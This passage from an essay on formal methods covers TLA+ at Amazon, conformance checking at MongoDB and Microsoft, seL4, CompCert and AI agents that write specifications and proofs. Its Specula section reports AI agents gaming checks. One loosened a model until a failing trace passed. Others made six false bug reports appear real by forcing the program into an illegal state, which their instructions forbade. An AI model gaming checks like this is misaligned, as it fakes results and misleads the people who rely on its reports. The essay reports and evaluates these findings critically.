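| Internal lock manager | A shared data structure | 223 | No errors found, one missed |
| Internal lock manager | Replication and reconfiguration | 318 | One error, and support for an optimisation |

The most striking error was in DynamoDB, which keeps several copies of customers' data to survive failures. Rath, who designed the replication, had written detailed informal proofs, and the team had tested the system extensively, including by deliberately causing failures. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a specification in a couple of weeks. He ran TLC on ten machines, and it found no error in one small, complicated part of the design. When he checked the wider algorithm, TLC found that a certain sequence of failures and recoveries could lose data.

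The shortest run that revealed this error had 35 steps. Rath's colleagues had missed it in design reviews, code reviews and tests, and he was convinced that more of the same work would not have found it. Amazon had seen combinations of events at least as complicated in its live systems, so a sequence like this could plausibly occur in practice. TLC later found two additional serious errors in other algorithms. Rath corrected all three and checked the designs again.

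This is unusually good evidence that model checking can find errors that other methods miss, because the other methods had been properly tried first. It doesn't show that they are worse overall, since reviewers and testers had presumably removed many easier errors before Rath used TLC. If he had begun with TLA+, a later review might have found mistakes that TLC had missed, such as one in something he had left out of the specification.

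The engineers missed a liveness error in the lock manager because they had not checked liveness. The only benefit they reported from that specification was greater confidence, and some of that confidence was misplaced. They also had no practical way to model a system that slows down, receives more requests because its clients keep retrying, and so slows down further. Amazon worried about such slowdowns as well as lost data.

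The second error in S3's data movement shows that an engineer who corrects a subtle design can easily introduce a new mistake. Once the specification exists, rerunning the checker to catch such mistakes takes little effort. The engineers also ran the checker on proposed optimisations, which they might otherwise have rejected as too risky.

### The industrial record

Amazon's report influenced other companies. In *A Systematic Literature Review on a Decade of Industrial TLA+ Practice*, Bögli, Tsigkanos and Kehrer (2024) studied 16 publications from 2013 to 2023 and found that seven cited it. Their search returned 290 results, of which 37 remained after they removed duplicates and rejected publications that, for example, didn't describe an industrial case. From those, they kept the 16 that covered four topics in reasonable depth: why the engineers used formal methods, what the model assumed,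 how it related to the code, and what drawbacks the engineers met.

The final 16 papers include work at Microsoft, Huawei, Alibaba, MongoDB, eBay, Audi and the French engineering company Thales. Ten of them concerned cloud systems. Engineers used TLA+ in early design in 81% of the papers, for debugging in 44% and during implementation in 38%, with some papers counted more than once. The papers mostly described errors that testing rarely reproduces, such as deadlocks. In one of the papers on Microsoft's Cosmos DB, engineers found behaviour that looked wrong but was correct and undocumented.

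All 16 papers reported benefits, which is a little more impressive because Bögli and colleagues included only papers that discussed drawbacks at least partially. The main drawbacks were the difficulty of learning the method and of choosing how much detail to model. Papers from Huawei and Thales described the learning curve as steep, whereas Amazon's engineers took two to three weeks to learn TLA+. This may be because many of the Amazon engineers already designed distributed algorithms for a living, and some were keen enough to learn TLA+ at weekends.

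The review's 81% figure describes published industrial cases and is based on 16 papers, so a single paper changes it by six percentage points. The number of distinct search results rose by about 3.7 each year, but many of these papers were not about industrial use. Bögli and colleagues acknowledge that this trend does not directly measure how many companies use TLA+.

For *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, Hubert Garavel, Maurice ter Beek and Jaco van de Pol invited 216 leading specialists to answer 30 questions about the past, present and future of the field, and 130 replied. About seven in ten chose engineers' lack of training as a limit on wider use in industry, which fits the complaints in the TLA+ papers. The survey is a good record of what specialists believe, but it is weaker evidence about whether the methods are worth using, because most respondents had built their careers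 on them and managers who had tried the methods and dropped them would not have been invited.

### Why failures go unpublished

Bögli and colleagues warn that the papers they studied probably lean towards success, since few people would write one solely about the limitations that made TLA+ impractical. A team that gives up after a month has an unfinished model and little to say about it. Its members may suspect that they used the tool badly, and their employer gains nothing by paying them to write about it. Researchers who develop a tool do have an incentive to write about using it. Jackson had built Nitpick before he used it on Mobile IPv6, and Wing had argued for applying model checking to software before she took part in the same study.

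Companies also hide successes. Bögli and colleagues mention intellectual property as a reason some uses never become public. A company that discovers its product can lose data may prefer to fix the problem quietly. The published record therefore probably understates how many errors engineers have found with TLA+ and overstates the share of attempts that succeed.

Published complaints usually come without a detailed case behind them. Qadir and Hasan quote Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the Internet's basic protocols, as writing that formal methods "have not yielded results commensurate with the effort to use them". They reply that he did not appreciate how far the tools had advanced. Neither side reports how many teams tried formal methods, how many hours they spent, and what they found, which is the information that would settle the matter.

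The bias toward publishing successes affects some conclusions much more than others. Anyone can check the Mobile IPv6 loop on paper, and it remains a flaw in the 1996 draft however many other Nitpick studies went unpublished. The same is true of Zave's counterexamples. But we can't judge a claim such as "TLA+ helps most teams that try it" without knowing about the unreported failures. The ten successes at Amazon would be good evidence of a high success rate there if they were the only attempts, but that is hard to confirm from outside.

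### What a fair comparison would need

Researchers have tried a few times to compare formal methods with the alternatives. In *Investigating the Influence of Formal Methods* (1997), Shari Lawrence Pfleeger and Les Hatton examined the London air traffic information system that Praxis had delivered. Praxis had designed some parts formally and others informally. The finished system was very reliable, but they found no compelling evidence that formal design alone had made the code better. The parts also did different jobs, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of the design method.

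Ann Sobel and Michael Clarkson (2002) compared teams of students who wrote a program to control lifts. All the teams trained in formal methods passed a standard set of tests, while fewer than half of the other teams did. Daniel Berry and Walter Tichy objected that the groups differed in more than their methods. For instance, the trained students had volunteered for the course and may have been more motivated.

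A better experiment would assign designs to methods at random and give each team the same number of hours, including the time needed to learn the tool. One group would write and check a partial specification, another would review the design or test a prototype, and a third would rewrite the design in careful prose. Without the third group, nobody could tell how much of the benefit came from the automatic search and how much from thinking hard about the design, which the Shuttle and space-station studies leave unclear. Judges who didn't know which method a team had used would decide which reported errors were real and how serious they were. The experimenters would also need to follow the finished systems for some years to learn what every group had missed.

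Such a study would be expensive. Suppose reviewers find a serious error in 30% of designs and model checking finds one in 50%, a large difference. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of designs needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 90

Two groups would need 180 designs. At three weeks each, that is 540 weeks of work, or more than ten years for one person, and the prose group would add another 270 weeks. The experimenters could reduce the number of designs by giving the same design to a team from each group. They could also plant known errors in the designs, which would save years of waiting, but the result would depend on whether the planted errors resembled the ones designers really make.

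## Does a checked design say anything about the running code?

Checking a design tells us about the code only if the code follows the design. TLC found no more errors in Rath's corrected DynamoDB design, but it checked only his specification and none of DynamoDB's code. A programmer may misread the design, or follow it at first and then change the code a year later without updating the model.

Only three of the 16 papers on industrial use of TLA+ that Bögli and colleagues reviewed discuss an automatic way to keep the model and the code consistent. One team generated the logic of relay circuits from its model, and two others translated C code into TLA+ or PlusCal. Translation prevents drift, but a model that follows the code line by line includes much of its detail, which makes the state space larger. The alternative is conformance checking, in which engineers keep a simpler model and test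 whether the code matches it.

### Comparing behaviours in both directions

In *Conformance Checking at MongoDB*, Davis (2025) treats a model and its code as two sets of possible behaviours. To generate tests from a model, a tool lists the model's behaviours and turns each into a test that makes the code follow the same steps. In trace validation, engineers record what the code does and check that the model allows it.

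The shared counter shows why the direction matters. Suppose the model adds one to the counter in a single step, while the code reads and writes it in separate steps. The model has two behaviours, since either process can go first, and in both the counter goes from 0 to 1 to 2. A tool turns these into two tests, each of which runs one process and then the other, and the faulty code passes both.

With trace validation, an engineer runs the two processes at the same time and logs the counter after each one finishes. If their steps overlap, the log can read 0, 1, 1. The model has no step in which a process finishes and the counter stays at 1, so TLC rejects the trace. But if the steps never overlap during the tests, every log reads 0, 1, 2 and trace validation misses the error.

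Generated tests work best on code that always gives the same output for the same input, because one run shows everything the code can do with that input. Trace validation suits code whose timing varies, but it covers only recorded runs.

### Two attempts at MongoDB

The database company MongoDB tried both methods at once, each on a different product. Its main database usually runs on three servers that each hold a copy of the data. The servers elect a leader, which adds each write to a log, and the others copy the log. A write is committed once a majority have it, and the system must never lose a committed write. The protocol resembles Raft, a widely used algorithm for keeping such logs consistent.

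Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer (2020), in *eXtreme Modelling in Practice*, report that two engineers spent ten weeks on trace validation for this database and then gave up. They had hoped to check traces from 423 handwritten tests and many random ones against all of the company's TLA+ models. They got as far as five handwritten tests and one random test against a single model, and only one handwritten test passed. (Davis later wrote that the traces never matched, but the 2020 paper records this one match.)

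Recording the traces was part of the trouble. The database has to log each change after it happens but before another server can see it, and the logging thread must hold several locks so that no other thread alters the values in the meantime. Threads must take locks in a fixed order or they can end up waiting for each other forever, and the logging code often needed a lock that came earlier in the order than one the thread already held. The engineers needed about a month to find safe places to log.

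The model caused more trouble because its writers had left things out on purpose. It described how servers learn which writes are committed, and it assumed there was never more than one leader. In the real system, an old leader and a new one can briefly coexist. The real system also counted servers towards a majority while they were still copying their initial data, which the model correctly forbade. This was a real flaw, but the company already knew about it. The flaw made one trace fail after four steps, leaving the other 2,683 steps unchecked.

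The engineers could fix the code, avoid the tests that triggered a difference, adjust the logs afterwards, or add detail to the model. They used a mix of the last three. Adjusting the logs risked hiding a real error. Adding detail increased the model from 42,034 states to 371,368 and the time to check it from 2 seconds to 14 minutes. The partial modelling that Jackson and Wing advised makes a model quick to check but, as MongoDB discovered, hard to compare with code. The engineers stopped when they realised that each further model would take nearly as much work as the first.

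Hirschhorn had much more success generating tests for Realm Sync, which synchronizes data on mobile devices with a server. Suppose two devices hold the list [1, 2, 3]. One changes the third element to 4 while the other deletes the second element. When the deleting device receives the change, its list has no third element, so the software must apply the change to the second position. Both devices then hold [1, 4]. The company had written these merge rules in C++ and was rewriting the server in Go, and the two versions had to merge changes identically.

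He translated the rules for lists, about 1,000 lines of C++, into TLA+ by hand. TLC crashed when one device swapped two elements and another moved one. The C++ code had the same error and would have called itself forever. The team dropped the swap operation.

He then had TLC list every case in which three devices each perform one operation on a three-element list. Without swaps, a device can replace an element in 3 places, insert one in 4, move one in 6 ways, delete one in 3 places, or clear the list, for a total of 17 operations. Three devices give 17³ = 4,913 combinations, which matches the number of tests his program produced. The C++ code passed them all. The tests covered all 86 branches of the merge rules. The handwritten tests had covered 18, and about eight million runs on random input had covered 79. The work took one engineer four weeks.

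These tests show that the code agrees with a copy of itself, which is what MongoDB needed for the rewrite. They are weaker evidence that the merge rules are good. The model's main requirement was that all devices end up with the same list, and Davis and colleagues point out that always clearing the list would satisfy it.

MongoDB later applied the more successful method to its main database. Will Schultz, Murat Demirbas and others wrote a TLA+ model of how its transactions should interact with WiredTiger, the component that stores the data. A modified version of TLC listed all the model's reachable states, and another program chose paths that covered them and turned each path into a series of calls to WiredTiger. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Towards model based verification of a key value storage engine* (2026), a model with two keys and two transactions produced 87,143 tests, which run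 in about 40 minutes. Because the engineers compared one component with a model written for it, they avoided most of what had gone wrong in 2020. The result still depends on the small-scope hypothesis, since the tests would miss any error that needs three transactions.

### Trace validation that worked

The Confidential Consortium Framework is Microsoft software for running applications on several computers whose operators need not trust one another. Its protocol for agreeing on a log began as Raft but has changed so much that no existing proof covers it. The framework has 63,000 lines of C++, and its developers merge about 16 changes a week. In *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) call their method "smart casual", after the dress code, because it falls between formal verification and ordinary testing.

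The team added 15 logging statements, mostly where a computer sends or receives a message or changes its role. This took about a day, because an existing test program ran all the computers under a single clock. The team also wrote a second TLA+ specification that reads the log one line at a time. For example, if the next line records that computer A sent entries to computer B, the specification allows only the model's "send entries" step, with A, B and the logged values filled in. If TLC reaches the end of the log, the model allows the run. If TLC gets stuck, engineers look at the last line it matched and work out whether the code, the model or the logging is wrong.

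The log gives the length of each computer's copy of the data but not the contents, and it doesn't record lost messages. TLC fills these gaps by trying every possibility the model allows. Only one has to fit the log, so the team had TLC follow each possibility to the end before trying another. For one specification, this cut the time to check a trace from about an hour to less than a second.

Howard and colleagues attribute some of MongoDB's difficulties to not letting TLC fill in missing values. Davis knew of this option in 2020 but worried that it would let errors through. The worry is reasonable, because the less a log records, the more easily some behaviour of the model will fit it. Microsoft still found serious errors with trace validation. It also had an easier problem. Its protocol code is about 2,200 lines long and already ran under controlled conditions, while MongoDB's is tens of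 thousands of lines long and runs many threads at once.

The work uncovered six serious errors, all of which the team fixed before they affected customers. One entered previously correct code when developers added support for changing the group of computers. During such a change, a new leader should need a majority of the old group and a majority of the new one, but the code required only a majority of the two groups combined. Suppose the group is changing from A, B and C to C, D and E. D could win with votes from C, D and E, while A, which has not yet heard of the change, wins with its own vote and B's. The system then has two leaders in the same election, which the protocol must never allow. TLC found this error after 48 hours on a machine with 128 processor cores. No customer had encountered it because operators had only ever added or removed one computer at a time. In that case, any majority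 of the old group shares a member with any majority of the new group, and each computer votes only once, so two leaders cannot both win.

The team found another error by combining trace validation with model checking. The leader keeps a number for each follower, recording how much of the follower's log is known to match its own. When a follower rejected a message, the model left this number unchanged, but traces showed that the code could reduce it. Nobody could tell from the traces whether this did any harm. The team changed one line of the model to match the code and ran a random search, which found a 34-state counterexample. An engineer turned it into a 150-line test, which confirmed that the real leader could treat writes as committed when they were not.

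In a third case, a follower could delete entries that the system needed to preserve committed writes. The existing tests already triggered this error, but their authors had not thought to check for it at the right moment. Trace validation exposed it because it compares the code with the model at every logged step.

Preparing trace validation for the main protocol took about two engineer-months, including improvements to TLC. A second, simpler specification took about one engineer-week, mostly from people who were not formal methods experts, so later specifications can take much less work. The checks now run automatically as developers change the code. Exhaustive model checking was too slow for that, so the team usually runs random searches with a time limit. Because the traces come from tests, trace validation can't detect mismatches between the model and code that the tests don't execute.

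### ShardStore and executable reference models

Amazon's engineers wrote their models of ShardStore in Rust, the same language as its code. ShardStore stores customers' data on the disks of S3, Amazon's file storage service. It has more than 40,000 lines of code, according to Demirbas (2021) in *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node*. Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in a paper with the same main title, describe how the team compared ShardStore with executable reference models, which are small programs that do the same job as part of ShardStore in the simplest possible way.

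Suppose part of the system looks up data by key. The real code has to arrange the data on disk, reclaim unused space and survive restarts, while a reference model can keep a table in memory. A test generates a random series of operations, such as storing "x" under key 5, deleting key 5, reclaiming space and reading key 5, and runs it on both the real code and the model. If the table has nothing under key 5 but the real code returns "x", the reclaiming step has probably brought deleted data back. The test reports the series of operations as a counterexample.

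Crashes make the comparison harder because a real system may lose a write it had not yet confirmed, while a table in memory never does. The model must therefore also specify which writes a crash may erase. To find timing errors, the team used Shuttle, a tool that runs the actual Rust code repeatedly with its threads in different orders.

The abstract of the team's talk on ShardStore says "We do not aim to achieve full formal verification". It uses "lightweight" to mean automatic, easy to use and able to keep up with changing code. That is looser than Jackson's definition, because random inputs do not cover every case, even within a small scope. But the tests run on the real code, so there is no need to assume that the programmers followed the design.

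Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues report that the work kept 16 issues from reaching production, including subtle errors in crash recovery and concurrency. Two formal methods experts took about nine months to develop the reference models. According to the talk slides, people without that background later wrote 20% of the model code, and a third of the engineers wrote new models or checks. This suggests the team could keep the models up to date without relying on the experts.

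The method also has limits. It is difficult to tell how much of ShardStore's behaviour the random tests cover, the interface is too large for the models to describe completely, and the checks leave out the code that connects ShardStore to the rest of S3. Howard and colleagues add that such tests explore only the states their test program can reach, whereas a model checker can explore a design well beyond what the code has done in tests.

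### Specula: AI agents that write the model

All of these projects needed people to write a model and then spend weeks or months comparing it with code. In its own account of the WiredTiger tests, MongoDB expressed optimism that large language models could eventually write the model as well. In July 2026, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Specula*, described a system that does this and most of the remaining work. Its agents are AI models that can read files, write code and run tools. By default, Specula uses the coding agent Claude Code with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8. It works in five stages:

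1. The agents read the code, documentation, bug reports and history of changes, and write down invariants, with evidence for each.
2. They write a general TLA+ model of the system. From it they derive smaller models of situations where errors seem likely, such as a computer losing its vote while the group changes.
3. They add logging to the code, run it, and use trace validation to find and correct differences between the model and the code.
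4. TLC searches the smaller models for violations of the invariants.
5. For each violation, the agents write a test that tries to make the real program fail in the same way.

When a stage fails, the agents can go back to an earlier one. For example, if they can't reproduce a violation, the model may be missing a condition that the code checks.

Choosing the invariants requires knowing both the textbook protocol and where the implementation deliberately departs from it. In standard Raft, a committed write must be on the disks of a majority of computers. MongoDB can be set to commit a write once a majority have it in memory, which is faster but less safe. The agents found this decision in the change history and wrote a weaker invariant for MongoDB. If they had used the textbook invariant, TLC would have reported MongoDB's deliberate choice as an error.

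Correcting the model creates a different problem, because an agent told to make a trace pass can loosen the model until it accepts the trace, for example by letting a computer vote for any candidate. A model that allowed everything would pass every trace validation but be useless. Cheng and colleagues call this overfitting and give an example from the version of Raft in the database Kudu.

In Raft, a follower that receives entries from the leader should delete its own entries only if they conflict with the new ones. To make a trace pass, the agent changed the model so that the follower always replaced the rest of its log. Suppose the follower holds entries 1, 2 and 3, all committed, and a delayed message arrives that contains only entry 2. A correct follower keeps entry 3 because entry 2 matches. The follower in the altered model deletes entry 3, and a different entry could later take its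 place, which would violate the invariant that two computers never commit different entries at the same position. TLC found the violation, and the agent corrected the model to delete only conflicting entries.

Trace validation therefore catches models that allow too little. Model checking catches models that allow too much, but only if they break an invariant someone has written down. When an invariant fails, the fault may also be in the code. In the Confidential Consortium Framework, for example, the code itself let a follower delete entries after an early message, much like the mistake the agent had introduced into the Kudu model. To tell the two cases apart, Specula tries to reproduce the failure in the real program. About 48% of the violations that reached this stage were real errors. The agents dismissed almost all the rest, citing evidence from the system, and used what they learned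 to correct the model or the invariants.

One of the real errors was in libgomp, a library that programs compiled with GCC use to run several threads at once. Threads waiting at a barrier for the others to arrive may be woken to do leftover work. On one path, the code woke a thread without marking that there was work to do, so the thread could go back to sleep and the program would hang forever. The error had been there for about five years, and a GCC developer confirmed it. Specula took about six hours to analyse the library, and people spent another hour and a half confirming this error and one other.

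### How strong is the evidence for Specula?

Cheng and colleagues report 249 errors in 48 systems, of which 207 were new. They had reported 89 to developers, who had confirmed 68 and fixed 24. The 68 confirmations are the strongest evidence because they came from people outside the project, but 46 of them come from four systems, including Autobahn, the code for a research paper. None of the 15 errors reported for MongoDB has been confirmed. A missing confirmation doesn't mean the error is false, because developers may not have replied or may not have heard about it yet.

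The researchers did the rest of the evaluation themselves, much of it with earlier versions of the tool. They ran the latest version on 14 of the 48 systems, where it found 136 of the 249 errors. They expect it would find more in the other 34, but did not have the resources to test all of them again.

Cheng and colleagues also say that Specula produced no false alarms, because its agents reproduced every error in the real code. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the reproductions were valid. With a weaker AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, 39 false errors reached the final stage. The agents rejected 33 of them but made the other six appear real by putting the running program into an illegal state, which their instructions forbade. Cheng and colleagues didn't see this with Opus 4.8. Someone outside the project could test this by rerunning the reproductions and checking that each starts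 from a state the program can reach.

On five of the systems, Specula found 62 errors, while Claude Code with the same prompts found two without special tools and three with the official TLA+ tools. But Specula also cost about 5 to 37 times as much to run as Claude Code without the tools. A fairer test would give each approach the same budget, perhaps by running the plain agent many times. The AI model also mattered greatly. With Sonnet 4.6, Specula found only 10 of the 62 errors, and with the smaller Haiku 4.5, none.

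SysMoBench, a benchmark for AI-written TLA+ models, comes from largely the same researchers. It scores whether a model has valid syntax, runs, agrees with traces of the code and satisfies invariants written by people. Specula scored 100% overall on the five systems, while Claude Code scored 81% without the TLA+ tools and 82% with them. All three approaches had perfect syntax, which suggests that writing valid TLA+ is no longer the main difficulty. The scores don't measure the quality of the invariants that Specula wrote for itself, because the benchmark used the researchers' invariants instead.

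Model checking found 200 of the 249 errors, and the agents noticed the other 49 while reading the code or writing the model. TLC found 187 of the 200 by breadth-first search, with a median counterexample of 9 steps. This fits the idea that many real errors have short counterexamples, but the search is biased towards those errors because it examines short runs first and stops when its time is up. It could easily miss an error like the 35-step one in DynamoDB. Specula also runs random searches of longer runs, which found the remaining 13. Fewer than 1% of its invariants concern liveness, although TLC's deadlock check also catches some liveness errors.

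If the results hold up elsewhere, they greatly reduce the cost of keeping a model up to date. Specula took a median of $57 and 3.7 hours per system, so a company could afford to build a new model for every major release instead of maintaining an old one. But a model built from the code describes what the code does, and someone must still decide what it should do. For about 87% of its invariants, Specula cites the code or its comments as evidence. If the programmers misunderstood the requirements, the code and comments may both contain the mistake, and an agent that relies on them could copy it into the specification.

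## What was given up by not proving full correctness?

Jackson and Wing conceded in 1996 that a lightweight approach "lacks power of expression and breadth of coverage". A team that stops short of a full proof has no assurance that the part it modelled is free of errors, and it learns nothing about the parts it left out. It also has no proof connecting the design to the machine code, and its separate results may not combine into a result about the whole system. Researchers have since completed full proofs of the seL4 operating system kernel and most of the CompCert C compiler, which recovered much, but not all, of what lightweight methods give up.

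### What each loss means in practice

A bounded check doesn't examine cases beyond its scope, though a proof by induction can cover them. Increasing the scope doesn't help with anything the model leaves out. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, by the testing company Antithesis, points out that the TLA+ specification of Raft covers only the core protocol. A database built on Raft must also manage its disks and communicate with its clients, and checking the core protocol can't find errors in those parts. Antithesis has a commercial interest in this argument, but MongoDB's trouble with traces supports it.

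Conformance checking narrows the gap between design and code, but only for the runs that engineers record or generate. The compiler may also mistranslate correct source code.

Results are also difficult to combine, as with the file-sharing service's separate specifications for permissions and storage. Theorems combine more easily because each states its assumptions. If the storage theorem assumes that only permitted users send requests, and the permissions theorem establishes this, together they give a theorem about the whole service. Two bounded checks combine only within both scopes, and only if the two models agree about everything they share.

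### When someone is looking for the errors

All of this matters much more when there is an attacker. Hoare had argued that the errors left in mature software are mostly too rare to do harm. Suppose a program fails on a single 64-bit number. Given a million random numbers a second, it will run for more than half a million years on average before it fails. An attacker who has worked out the number can make it fail at once. A team that has caught 99% of the errors therefore can't take much comfort in that, because an attacker needs only one of the rest.

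The most serious loss is that anything left out of the model goes unchecked. A team can raise the scope to catch more errors in what it has modelled, but an attack through something absent from the model will never appear as a counterexample. The missing link to the code is nearly as serious, since many attacks exist only in code. For example, an attacker may send more data than a program has reserved space for and so overwrite other parts of its memory. Checking a design model would usually miss this attack because the model doesn't represent memory.

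### seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Nothing can protect the rest of the system from an error in it. Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group behind it, completed the proof of its C code in 2009. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and the proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C. The proof itself ran to 200,000 lines. The whole project, including the kernel's design and a lot of new research, took about 25 person-years.

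*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a proof in three layers. The top layer is an abstract specification of what each request to the kernel does, the middle layer is a more detailed, executable specification, and the bottom layer is the C code. The team used a theorem prover to show that each lower layer does only what the layer above allows, a relation known as refinement. They later used another tool to extend the proof to most of the machine code that GCC, a standard compiler, produced from the C.

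The proof establishes that, if its assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, never gets stuck in a loop, and resists malformed requests and buffer overflows. It also uncovered 144 errors in the C code, in addition to the 16 already found through student projects and an effort to move the kernel to another processor. One error involved a chip that returns 255 when no interrupt is waiting. Most of the code checked for 255, but one place checked for 0. Because the first 16 errors didn't come from systematic testing, the figures don't show how proof compares with thorough testing.

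Refinement also lets results combine. The team proved that, in the abstract specification, a program can't change data it has no authority over, and refinement meant this also held for the code. This took 7.4 person-months, about a tenth of what the team estimated for proving it directly about the C code.

Secrecy took longer because refinement doesn't automatically preserve it. Suppose a specification allows an operation to return either 0 or 1. Code that always returns one bit of another program's password satisfies the specification but leaks the bit. The team spent 18.5 person-months removing such choices from the abstract specification and updating the proofs, then another 20.4 on the secrecy proofs.

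The theorems still assume that the hardware works as described, and that the assembly code, the start-up code and the management of the processor's caches are correct. Such assumptions can fail. On one development board, the team saw frequent interrupts that were impossible under its model. The model also omits cache timing, so the secrecy proof doesn't rule out attacks in which one program learns about another's data by timing its own memory accesses.

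Unmodelled parts are a problem for full proofs too, but a full proof makes it harder to leave something out by accident. The writer of a TLA+ model can forget that a computer may crash. Someone proving a theorem about code has to account for every line inside the proof's boundary or, as Klein and colleagues put it, "the proof forces us to be complete".

### CompCert and the random programs

A proof about source code is of limited use if the compiler introduces errors. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes a compiler with a proof that the compiled program behaves as the source program does. Safety properties proved about the source therefore also hold for the machine code. According to Leroy's 2011 slides, *Verifying a compiler*, the proof took 50,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq and four person-years.

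Even full proofs can be combined only if one establishes what the other assumes. The seL4 proof could not simply build on CompCert's, because CompCert's theorem relies on guarantees of the C standard that kernel code deliberately breaks. The seL4 team checked GCC's output instead.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) independently tested CompCert in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have exactly one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the majority, that compiler was probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 errors to the developers of 11 compilers, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

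Researchers found six silent mistranslations in CompCert, all in a part of the compiler that the proof did not cover. One of the mistranslated programs checked whether −1 is at most a value that can only be 0 or 1. This is true, but CompCert compared them as unsigned numbers, which turns −1 into more than four billion. Two more errors came from an incomplete specification of the PowerPC processor. The specification omitted the fact that a 16-bit instruction field can't hold anything below −32,768. CompCert produced an instruction with −44,432 in that field, but the next tool in the chain rejected it.

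In about six CPU-years of testing, Yang and colleagues found no mistranslations in CompCert's proved optimisation stages, but they found some in those stages of every other compiler they tested. This contrast is some of the best evidence that full proof works in practice. CompCert's main developer responded to their bug reports by extending the proof to more of the front end. CompCert is still in development, and its 2025 documentation lists four supported processor families.

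### Errors in proved distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code, tested it with unreliable networks and disks, and found 16 errors:

| Location | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code between the proved part and the network, disk or operating system | 11 | Verdi erased its old copy of the data before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
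| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out a repeated request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success when the prover had crashed |

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for errors in the verified systems' protocols and found none. By contrast, users and developers of four widely used systems without proofs had reported 12 protocol errors in one year. The researchers warn against comparing total numbers of errors, because the systems differ greatly in size and use. But the errors they found outside the protocols were in the same kinds of places as CompCert's.

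An attacker could exploit one error in Verdi. The server used spaces and line breaks to separate commands, but also accepted them in key names. A client could request a key whose name contained a line break and a second command, and the server would carry out both the request and the hidden command. The proof did not prevent this because the mistake was in the unproved code that passes requests to the proved part.

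Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to disable the code that recognises repeated requests, and the altered system still passed verification. If a request adds $100 to an account and the network delivers it twice, such a system could add $200. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not regard it as an error, since their definition of the property did not include repeated requests. Their code did handle repeated requests correctly, but verification would not have caught the mistake if a later programmer had broken it, and a customer could easily have assumed that it would.

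These cases show that proof covers behavior beyond a bounded check's scope and, with enough work, links the design to the machine code. Proved results can also be combined when their assumptions match. But a full proof, like a partial specification, can fail because the specification is too weak or because the surroundings behave differently from their description. A full proof makes these remaining risks easier to find, since testers can concentrate on its assumptions. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for only the unproved parts, and these tests detected 13 of the 16 errors.

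### Strong evidence for a few properties

Jackson later kept the focus on the greatest risks but called for stronger evidence about them. In *A direct path to dependable software* (2009), he argued that developers should produce direct evidence that their software satisfies its dependability claims. Most had relied on the indirect argument that software built using good practices should be dependable. He expected direct evidence to be more credible, and cheaper because developers could concentrate on the work that mattered most.

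Suppose a company claims that its radiation machine never exceeds the prescribed dose. A record of careful design reviews is indirect evidence. Direct evidence would show why the dose can't increase at each step from the doctor's entry to the beam. This might take a proof about one small piece of code, tests of a sensor, and an argument about what happens if the sensor fails.

Jackson had already led a committee that took this approach in a 2007 report for the US National Academies, *Software for Dependable Systems: Sufficient Evidence?*, which he edited with Martyn Thomas and Lynette Millett. The committee wanted strong evidence for a few critical properties.

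In a dependability case, someone has to explain why the claim is true, so a search that found no counterexample is not enough. The case also makes unmodelled parts of the system harder to overlook. For example, a claim about the dose a patient receives concerns the sensor and the operator as well as the program.

The seL4 figures give a rough idea of when proving only selected properties saves work. The team estimated that proving directly on the C code that programs can't change data without authority would have taken about six person-years. The full correctness proof took 11, excluding general tools. A team that needed only this property could have saved several person-years by proving it alone. If the team also needed secrecy, proving full correctness first would probably have been less work than proving both properties directly, since the secrecy proof took about 41 person-months even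 with the correctness proof in place.

### Does proof still cost ten times as much?

The seL4 figures also allow a test of Jackson and Wing's claim that proof usually takes ten times as much effort as specification. The abstract specification took 4 person-months and the kernel's own proofs took 11 person-years, 33 times as much. Including the 3 person-months for the executable specification lowers the ratio to 19. But a later specification of the kernel's access rights took 7.2 person-months, and the proof linking it to the abstract specification took 17.2, only 2.4 times as much. Tenfold was a reasonable rule of thumb, but it was too low for the central proof, and the ratio varied widely even within one project.

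Klein and colleagues estimated that a second kernel of this kind, including its proof, would cost about twice as much as an ordinary kernel. Later changes add to that cost. Small optimisations that took a day to write took two or three days to prove, and one feature that altered less than 5% of the code took about a person-year to prove.

AI models can now write many proofs themselves. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave AI models formal specifications and asked for code that provably met them. They assembled 12,504 specifications in three languages. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. An automatic solver does much of the proving in Dafny and Verus, while Lean leaves more of it to the model. The sets of tasks also differ in size, so the success rates are not directly comparable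 across languages. The success rate on the narrower task of verification in Dafny had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

Researchers have since moved on to larger tasks. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes VeriStruct, a system that verified nearly all the functions in 11 data-structure modules, including hash maps and B-trees. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses a benchmark, Dalek Bench, in which AI models complete or repair proofs within an existing code repository. That is much closer to maintaining the seL4 proof than writing a single function is.

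These results measure success rather than effort, and none involves a system like seL4. Lahiri still lists side effects, concurrency and complex dependencies as open problems. But for small functions, the tenfold ratio has probably already reversed, because an AI model can often supply the proof with little human effort, while a person still has to think about the specification.

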